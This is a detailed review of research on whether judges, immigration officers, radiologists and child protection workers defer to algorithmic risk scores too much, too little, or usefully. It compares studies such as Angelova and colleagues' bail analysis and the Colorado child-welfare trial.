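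Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using the high-risk defendants as a comparison group. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50 per cent. Some of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

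A second check supports this conclusion. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had none of the checklist's risk factors, so the judge would have learned almost nothing from hearing that they were low-risk. The share of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. In a simple model, the judge compares two expected costs:

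- cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct
- cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing them

The judge sets money bail if the expected loss to the judge is greater from release than from money bail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer 4 units of blame. The expected loss from release is then 0.8 units. If money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge counts that as a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss from money bail is 0.5 units, so the judge sets it. If a recommendation to release the defendant cuts the blame to 2 units, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4 units, and the judge releases the defendant without having changed the estimate of the risk.

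The Kentucky figures fit this explanation but do not measure blame directly. Albright also offers anecdotes. After New York State changed its bail laws, judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail went on to kill, and critics complained that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. A decision that goes against a recommendation can therefore bring more blame than the same decision made without one.

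A recommendation to detain protects an official in the same way, and can make release harder. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) consider the risk that immigrants will flee or endanger the public, then decide whether to detain or release them. Until June 2017, the agency's risk tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

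Because the change was sudden, Hausman could compare decisions made before and after it. Releases fell from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers followed the tool's detention advice almost as often as before, and when they ordered a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule it.

The tool now recommended detention in nearly every case, so the recommendation had become much less informative. Officers who weighed the advice against what they knew of each person should have begun overriding it far more often. Hausman concludes that lower-level officials may adjust their reliance on a tool very little, and warns that an agency can use this to change policy without announcing it.

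### Obedience or bias

Before the change, officers in the ICE study overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time, but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. This makes the study harder to explain as automation bias, because people who trusted the tool too much would have followed both kinds of recommendation.

Hausman suggests that officers may have accepted nearly all detention advice because they lacked independence. They answer to supervisors, whereas judges are freer to disagree, and Hausman knows of no court where judges almost always followed a tool's advice to detain. ICE's leaders wanted more detention and changed the tool to get it. Officers who went along may have understood that the tool had stopped distinguishing between low and high risk, and followed it because doing so was now the policy. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*,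 obtained the tool's method and concluded that political preferences had driven its design.

Officers may also have influenced the tool's output. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE records from the New York City area, accuses officers of manipulating the tool to detain low-risk immigrants. If so, officers and the tool sometimes agreed because officers had made it produce the answer they wanted.

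Defenders of the view can reply, correctly, that an officer who will not contradict the tool protects nobody from its errors, whether the motive is trust, fear or loyalty. But the motive matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. A course on automation bias might help an officer who trusts the tool too much, but it would not help one who expects the supervisor to reverse any release.

The Kentucky study raises a similar difficulty. The legislature recommended more releases, so judges who then released more people were doing what elected lawmakers had asked. Their change in behaviour proves that recommendations have influence, but whether they relied on them too much depends on whether their own decisions would have been better. They also did not follow the recommendations very closely. The rate of release without money bail rose by 50 per cent from about 32 per cent, which still left roughly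 half of the low-risk and moderate-risk defendants facing money bail.

### Planted errors and borrowed tasks

The experiments avoid the problem of policy, because nobody orders the participants to agree with the model. But the advice they give participants contains an unusual number of errors. Qazi and colleagues put errors into the advice on three of six cases, Beck and colleagues put them into four of the seven figures they scored, and in a well-known mammography experiment 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Researchers do this because a study with few errors would need many more participants.

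A high error rate exaggerates the total harm. If wrong advice lowers a physician's score by 28 points on each case it affects, errors in half the cases lower the overall score by 14 points. Errors in one case out of twenty would lower it by only 1.4 points, and good advice on the other nineteen might easily make up for that.

Testing people with a model that is often wrong can also make distrust look more useful than it is. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate than those with positive ones, because they let fewer errors through. But four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have scored better than accepting every one. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the workers with negative attitudes might well have been the less accurate group.

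Planting errors in a study could make deference look less serious than it is. A professional who has seen a model give good advice for months has less reason to check the next answer than a volunteer who keeps noticing mistakes, and so may be more likely to miss a rare error. Beck and colleagues found no such effect, but they tested it over a much shorter period than months of use. Workers who began with three wrong figures treated the next seven much as workers who began with three correct ones did.

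Another objection is that many of the studies that found automation bias did not test professionals on their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, such as members of the public predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave experts work unlike their own. The few that tested professionals on tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and all four studies that found none also tested professionals on such tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants defer because they have no incentive to review the advice properly.

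This is a serious challenge to the view, but comparing a dozen or so studies cannot settle it. In most of the studies that found automation bias, participants also had to predict the future from incomplete information, which is harder than identifying something already present in an image or a record. Task difficulty might explain the results just as well as lack of motivation. If it does, the finding gives little reassurance about child protection workers and judges, whose work consists largely of such predictions. Beck and colleagues' results are also weak evidence against the motivation theory, because a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, but the bonus was only 75 pence and may have been too small to matter.

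*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a model is useful to clinicians. A doctor might reject a model's diagnosis but order a useful test because of it, and a count of accepted and rejected answers would miss that benefit.

The pathology study avoids several of these problems because it tested experts on a familiar task, using a working model and no planted errors. Rosbach and colleagues do not think automation bias was the main bias they observed. The experts changed sides to agree with the model in only 67 of the 560 assessments, and they seemed reluctant to accept a figure that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the model was right.

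## The view that professionals override models too readily

Supporters of the second view would expect the pathologists' reluctance to accept a figure that contradicted their first estimate. They agree that models make mistakes, but think that the professionals who overrule them usually make more. Arithmetic supports this view when the model is more accurate than the professional, because the model is then right in most disagreements over yes-or-no questions, as in the hundred invented cases.

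### Clinicians against formulas

The dispute predates AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same answer. Meehl concluded that the research then available favoured the statistical method.

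Later reviews had similar results. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* surveyed 136 comparisons on a wide range of subjects and found that the mechanical method almost always did as well or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate. The advantage is modest, but it is hard to dismiss a formula that usually does at least as well as an expert and costs far less.

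Grove and Lloyd's *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction* argues that Meehl's crucial step was to separate gathering information from combining it. A nurse may be the only person who can notice that a patient has become confused, but an equation is a better way to work out how much that confusion should count alongside the patient's age and blood pressure. Professionals who rightly believe that their observations are irreplaceable may wrongly conclude that the way they weigh those observations can't be improved.

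Comparing a clinician's accuracy with a formula's does not show what happens when the clinician sees the formula's answer and can reject it. Sensible clinicians might follow it most of the time and reject it only with good reason.

### An equation that people rarely looked at

Doctors have often ignored the formula altogether rather than overriding it. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes an emergency department where researchers required physicians to use an accurate formula for suspected heart disease. Once its use became optional, the physicians applied it to 2.8 per cent of patients. In a separate survey, 96 per cent of American emergency physicians knew of a simple and effective rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31 per cent said they used it always or most of the time.

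Sieck and Arkes suspected that people neglect such aids because they overrate their own judgement. In their first experiment, 114 students played lawyers who had to predict whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. Real respondents to a national survey stood in for the jurors, so the researchers knew their answers. The students saw five facts about each respondent: age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and attitude to sex before marriage. About half the students could also click a button to see an equation's prediction. The researchers told them that the equation had been right for 77 per cent of the people whose data were used to build it, and that it might do slightly worse on new people. It was right for 74 per cent of new people.

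The students practised on 120 jurors and then judged another 60. Students who had received outcome feedback during practice clicked the button for 30 per cent of the final jurors, compared with 43 per cent for students who had received none, a difference that could be due to chance. Students without the button got about 62 per cent right. Students with it got 65 per cent right, but could have reached about 74 per cent by copying the equation every time. Even judging jurors only by their attitude to sex before marriage would have got 70 per cent right.

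Afterwards, the students estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The average guess was 61 per cent among students who had received no feedback and 49 per cent among those who had. The true figure was about 25 per cent in both groups. Feedback lowered the students' estimates, but it had improved neither their accuracy nor their confidence while they were making the judgements.

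To test whether overconfidence makes people neglect the equation, the researchers tried to reduce overconfidence and see whether people then used the equation more. Showing people a chart of their confidence beside their accuracy did not work. In a third experiment, with 75 students, the researchers had some of them answer questions from memory about how overconfident they had been during practice. These students then looked at the equation for 68 per cent of jurors, compared with 48 per cent in the control group. They got 68 per cent right, compared with 64 per cent in the control group, but still did worse than the equation.

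Overconfidence was probably not the only cause, because students in the first experiment who disliked statistics looked at the equation much less. Expertise may make the problem worse, though it is fair to object that these students had none to be confident about. Sieck and Arkes describe an earlier study in which people guessed which of three baseball players had won an annual award, with the help of a rule that was right about 75 per cent of the time. Those who knew more about baseball were more confident, relied on the rule less and got fewer answers right.

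### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered a different explanation, that people give up on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily than the model's smaller ones.

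Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found something close to the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from people. This preference was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgement rather than somebody else's. Experienced forecasters, including some who worked in national security, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

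The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because aversion appeared mainly among people who had seen the algorithm err. A child protection team that rarely learns which scores were wrong has few chances to develop that aversion. If such a team overrides its model too often, the more likely reason is that its members prefer their own judgement, as Logg's forecasters did.

### Judging overrides when half the evidence is missing

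Bail judges are a better test than students, because they are professionals doing their own job. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 of them in a large city on the American east coast, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. Software gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, in about 16 per cent of cases, and release otherwise. The judges also saw a report with details that the software ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

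The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. Some of these overrides may have come from judges who agreed with the software's ranking of defendants but wanted to release more of them. To separate this motive from disagreement about who was dangerous, the researchers held the release rate constant. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the resulting misconduct with what they would expect if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A judge who differs from the software only about how many people to release will do exactly as well as the scores on this test. A judge who is better than the scores at identifying risky defendants will have less misconduct, and a worse one will have more.

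In symbols, the effect of a judge's discretion is:

effect = judge's misconduct rate − misconduct rate under the scores at the same release rate

Court records supply the judge's rate but not the other one, because some low-scoring defendants were in jail and had no chance to misbehave. Angelova and colleagues estimated it from differences between judges. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, it is close to random which judge hears the case, so the judges deal with similar people but release very different shares of them. The method has five steps:

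1. Take all the defendants below some cut-off score, such as the 84.5 per cent whom the software recommended releasing.
2. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released, and the share of those released who went on to misconduct.
3. Plot the 62 judges on a graph, draw a line through them, and extend it to the point where a judge would release the whole group. The line's height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. For this group it is 13.8 per cent.
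4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and join the results into a curve that gives the scores' misconduct rate at any release rate from just under 70 to 100 per cent.
5. Compare each judge with the curve at that judge's own release rate, allowing for the fact that a judge with few cases may look good or bad by chance.

Suppose a judge releases 84.5 per cent of defendants and 16 per cent of those released commit misconduct. At that release rate, the curve gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent, so the judge's departures from the scores have added 2.2 percentage points.

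The third step involves only a little guesswork, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line does not have to extend far. The method adds a great deal of information. If the researchers had only assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the scores could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

### Ninety per cent of judges

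Using this method, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15 per cent. The results were similar when the researchers joined the curve in other ways or drew the line only as far as the most lenient judge.

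They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could easily be much higher or lower. The estimate rests on comparing the misconduct rate among released defendants, 15.9 per cent, with the estimated rate for all defendants, 14.7 per cent. If these rates are right, the defendants in jail were less risky than those released, although the gap between the rates is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimate.

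Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so bad luck does not explain the differences between judges. The weaker judges overrode the software about as often as the better ones, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, but they used the details that the software left out differently. They were more reluctant to release people who had an address in another state or no telephone number, which were poor guides to misconduct.

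Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, usually after a different judge had released them. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The extra detentions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate, and the judges returned to normal within a few shifts.

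Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from hiring, where managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse recruits. They also cite contrary evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply. The successful 10 per cent of judges may have had similar knowledge, and they are important evidence for the view that professionals can correct a model.

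### What if the judges wanted something else?

These results count against the judges only if the judges were trying to prevent misconduct. A judge might detain a man accused of beating his partner even though he is likely to turn up in court, or release a mother so that her children do not go into care. Decisions like these would make the judge look unskilled by the researchers' measure, even though they did what the judge intended.

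Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city does not allow such aims. Judges are instructed to consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether judges had other aims anyway. If judges cared mostly about violence, they should have done better when only violent arrests were counted, but the results were similar. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate ones do not seem to have given up accuracy for racial fairness. When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

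The replies work well against the idea that judges favoured whole categories of defendant or worried about one type of misconduct, but less well against the idea that their aims depended on the individual. For example, sorting defendants by age and charge would not reveal that a judge was releasing parents of young children. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges had such aims, the study would still show that they did badly at the task the law sets them, but not that they had misjudged the risk.

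Other evidence suggests that judges sometimes also aim to protect themselves. A later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to their earlier behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Their view of the risk is unlikely to have changed with the electoral calendar. Fear of blame may have led Kentucky's judges to follow recommendations, and it could also explain some of the overrides in this city, including the harsh ones after a shocking case.

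The comparison may also overstate the better judges' skill at prediction. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to put defendants under supervision, and more likely to require treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, they account for some of these judges' advantage.

### Radiologists who underweight the model

An experiment can avoid many of these doubts by asking professionals what they believe as well as what they would do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

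Every radiologist saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most participants read X-rays from a different set of 15 patients under each of the four combinations. Another group read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four, waiting at least two weeks before seeing a patient again. The rest read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the model and then with it. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen the patient histories.

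The model was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no patient history, but it agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw the model's probabilities moved their own about 18 per cent closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took 4 per cent longer. Seeing the patient's history did reduce their average error, by 4 per cent.

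Radiologists became more accurate when the model gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and when they had been unsure themselves. They became less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability, and when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers compared them with somebody who combines evidence correctly. The comparison uses odds, which are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some number, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

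log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(multiplier from the model's output)

Here *own odds* are the radiologist's odds before seeing the model's output. Someone who combined these odds with the model's output correctly would have d = 1 and b = 1. The version that best fitted the radiologists' answers had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26. If the model's output ought to multiply the odds by 6, a radiologist with b = 0.26 multiplies them by only about 1.6.

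Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and it is strong evidence that trained professionals give a good model too little weight. But it does not explain why the model failed to help. A radiologist who adjusts in the right direction, but too little, still ends up nearer the right answer than one who does not adjust at all. The radiologists must have been making another mistake for the model to do harm.

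### Counting the same evidence twice

The professionals mistakenly treated the model's output as independent of what they had already seen. A radiologist and a model may both draw on the same shadow in an X-ray. The model's agreement then adds much less evidence than a second opinion based on different information.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a suspicious shadow multiplies those odds by 6.

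| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees the shadow | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Model's output is independent evidence, also worth a factor of 6 | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| Model's output reflects the same shadow and nothing else | 6 to 9 | 40% |

A radiologist who overlooks the overlap will say 80 per cent when the right answer is 40. Real cases usually fall somewhere between the last two rows. If the model's output reflects both the shadow and something the radiologist missed, it might double the odds to 12 to 9, or 57 per cent.

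The radiologists in the experiment made both errors, which have opposite effects in this example. The weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated imply that a radiologist who saw the shadow and then the model's output would arrive at about 53 per cent. That is too low if the model added independent evidence and too high if it added nothing.

Overlooking the overlap can also move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the model gives a 30 per cent probability for the same condition, which is three times the usual rate, but normally gives 70 per cent for X-rays with a shadow like this one. The lower figure suggests that the shadow is probably harmless, so the radiologist should become less worried. A radiologist who compares it only with the usual rate would instead take it as support for their suspicion. The researchers estimate that the overlap reversed the meaning of the model's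 output in 22.5 per cent of assessments, and in those cases seeing the output made radiologists less accurate.

Telling professionals to trust the model more is therefore risky. A radiologist who gave its output full weight but still ignored the overlap would go from 53 per cent to about 80 in a case where the right answer is 40. Adopting the model's probability outright avoids double counting and would have brought most of these radiologists closer to the specialists' opinion, but it discards what they learned from the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the model rather than both.

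Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers also tried several other reference standards, including one limited to cases where the specialists' verdict was clear, and the pattern held. Results varied considerably around the average, and 48 per cent of the radiologists became more accurate with the model. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that those who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the model, which fits Sieck and Arkes's explanation of why people neglect good advice.

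The participants were new to the model, and radiologists who use one every day may come to override it less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, although some still rejected about half. Patients' death rates did not change. The radiologists may have been rejecting correct findings at first, or they may have stopped catching false alarms by the end, and their rate of agreement with the software cannot show which.

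## The view that professionals add knowledge the model lacks

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's history, which the model did not use. The third view starts from cases like this. Its supporters can accept Meehl's conclusion about formulas and still argue that professionals may be right to override even a very accurate model when they know something important that the data leave out.

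In child protection, the model often lacks the information that prompted the call. The Colorado model relies mainly on a family's past records and uses nothing from the new allegation. A child with no history can therefore get a low score even when the caller has described clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child may score 20 because of a long family history, even though the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. According to Grimon and Mills, workers saw examples like these in training, so they knew the score didn't reflect the new allegation.

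Professionals may also have aims that the model's target does not capture. A social worker wants to protect children, but also to spare families needless and sometimes traumatic investigations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) gives an example from shops, where managers can improve on automatic stock orders by considering the cost of handling goods in the store, which the ordering software does not account for.

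### Highest risk and greatest benefit

A child protection agency has to consider whether its involvement would reduce the danger to a child, as Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. A risk score estimates only how great the danger is. In an invented example, an agency receives reports about 400 families with one child each, and can investigate 200 of them. The families fall into four groups of 100.

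| Group of 100 families | Children harmed without investigation | Children harmed with investigation | Children protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long history, caseworker already visits | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| B: some history, violent new partner | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| C: little history, parent recently began using drugs | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| D: no history, minor complaint | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A perfect risk score would rank group A first and group B second. Investigating those 200 families would protect 17 children, while investigating groups B and C would protect 27. Workers who chose B and C would seem to neglect the families at greatest risk, and a researcher who compared their choices with the score would count 100 bad overrides.

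If an investigation reduced every family's risk by the same proportion, the families at highest risk would benefit most, and the agency could follow the score. The argument for discretion therefore requires that benefits vary in some other way, and that workers can tell who would benefit. They can't easily learn this from experience, because nobody sees what happens to the same child both with and without an investigation. But they can sometimes work it out. For example, if a colleague investigated the family last month, another investigation will probably add little.

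### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills's trial covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if somebody reported it again. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

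The researchers counted hospital visits starting 30 days after the report, so that treatment arranged by an investigator would not count as new harm. There were about 17 injury admissions per 100 children whose scores were hidden, and about 13 per 100 whose scores were available. This is the 21 per cent fall, which earlier versions of the paper put at 29 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 39 per cent. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time.

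The researchers also combined six kinds of visit into an index of harm, including injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that better care might have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result that would occur by chance slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. They had chosen the six measures before the trial but not how to combine them, and most of the other methods they tried gave similar results. The tool was temporarily unavailable in about a tenth of the cases assigned to show a score, and those children did no better than the ones whose scores were hidden, which suggests that the benefit came from the score.

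Hospital records are a useful check because the agency does not write them. They are still a proxy, because they miss the many neglected children who never go to hospital and include many children who were hurt in accidents. The total number of visits hardly changed, which suggests that families were not avoiding hospitals for fear of being reported.

The random assignment also had errors. The researchers excluded 238 children whose original assignment the software had overwritten, and another 80 switched from hidden to visible scores during the trial. Under an extreme assumption about those 80, the estimated benefits shrink by about a sixth and are no longer statistically significant.

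### Better choices without following the score

Seeing the score did not change the share of children whom teams investigated. More surprisingly, it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. This may be partly because 30 per cent of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, like the families in group A who already had a caseworker.

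The score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team could see the score, compared with 6 per cent when it could not. The investigators did not normally know the score. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the score was available, which suggests that teams were missing fewer children in danger.

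Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the reduction in harm was in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long history, so they could think about how the new allegation fitted into it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. Teams can therefore be using the score even if their decisions do not rise steadily with it.

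Grimon and Mills also suggest that workers considered who would benefit from an investigation, but the trial supports this less directly than it supports the claim that workers have useful facts the model lacks. Their tests show that teams became better at finding children who were injured or likely to come to harm, which is skill at judging risk. A team could have that skill without knowing which families an investigation would help. The researchers also cannot rule out that seeing any number, high or low, simply reminded teams to look at the family's history.

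### What the score would have done alone

Even if teams did well without following the score, they might have done better by following it. The trial could not test this directly, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score and forbids others. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened to the children whose scores were hidden if the agency had investigated the same number of them, always choosing those with the highest scores. They divided the children into four groups.

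| | Score would choose investigation | Score would not choose investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without the investigation |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract a possible benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

For the children whom only the score would have chosen, the calculation is:

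estimated harm = the larger of (actual harm − R) and the minimum possible harm

R is how much an investigation would reduce harm, and the minimum is the index for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows R, so the researchers tried a range of values.

The assumptions favour the score because investigations that only the teams would have ordered are assumed to do no good, while those that only the score would have ordered help as much as R allows. Even so, when R was below 1 standard deviation, estimated harm under the score alone was higher than actual harm among children whose teams could see the score. For larger values of R, harm was about equal under the two approaches. A benefit of 1 standard deviation would be very large, since children who went into foster care differed from other children by only about half that much.

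This is reasonable evidence against expecting a large gain from automation in this county, but it does not prove that the teams were better, because the difference in harm was small enough to be due to chance. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation in efficiency is too strong. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from using the score to prevent harm that would never have led to a hospital visit. More than half of the children had no hospital visits after the report, so on this measure an investigation could not have helped them.

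The calculation also tests only one way of automating the decision, using a model that has no information about the current allegation. The researchers tried an imaginary rule of investigating the children who later suffered the most harm. It did better than the teams if an investigation reduced harm by more than about half a standard deviation. No real model could predict harm that accurately, but one with better data might outperform the model tested.

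An agency could also let teams decide most cases but require them to investigate every child with a score of 20. The children with this score whom teams left uninvestigated went on to suffer almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 more when they could. Forcing teams who could see the score to investigate these children would probably have prevented little additional harm, although this comparison is also imprecise.

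### Where following the score seemed to help

Baron and colleagues ran a 14-month randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors who received a risk score placed more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

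Supporters of the second view could also cite this result, because supervisors acted more on high scores and outcomes improved. It does not contradict the Colorado result, since the supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, while the Colorado teams were deciding whether to investigate at all. A family at very high risk might gain little from another investigation but a lot from services. If so, both groups could have helped children, the Northampton supervisors by following the score's ranking and the Colorado teams by departing from it.

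The trials also measured success differently. Reports of maltreatment fell in Northampton, but in Colorado new reports fell by only about 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure because they depend on who is in contact with the family. In their trial, reports from the police fell and reports from schools rose, though neither change was statistically significant. In Northampton, reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer lived in the homes that people had been reporting. That could still be a success if those homes were dangerous, but it makes the result hard to compare with a fall in injuries.

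Giving professionals a score may change their decisions only slightly. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county in the western United States where a technical problem let screening teams see scores only in the morning. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, teams with the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports and chose a less intrusive approach more often. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded over time.

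### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County allowed a more direct test of whether workers can correct a model. After the county introduced its first tool in August 2016, the software sometimes read parts of a family's record as zero, so workers saw the wrong score, though they could still open the records themselves. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

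Workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores shown on the screen. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only around 30 per cent of the others. The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

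Workers also resisted some false alarms. A report was flagged if its score for predicted risk of foster placement was 18 or higher, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

Workers who ignored the score would also have matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones, just by reading the records. But these workers did not ignore it, since they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have deserved the flag before the tool arrived and 71 per cent afterwards. They seem to have used the score while continuing to check other information. They could have done this without noticing that the software was faulty, and the study does not show that they noticed.

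Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the same events two years later and found that the fault had not affected families at random. Families whose scores were too low tended to be at greater risk than other families with the same correct score, which may be why workers investigated them more often. After accounting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, the researchers still found that workers avoided missing these cases.

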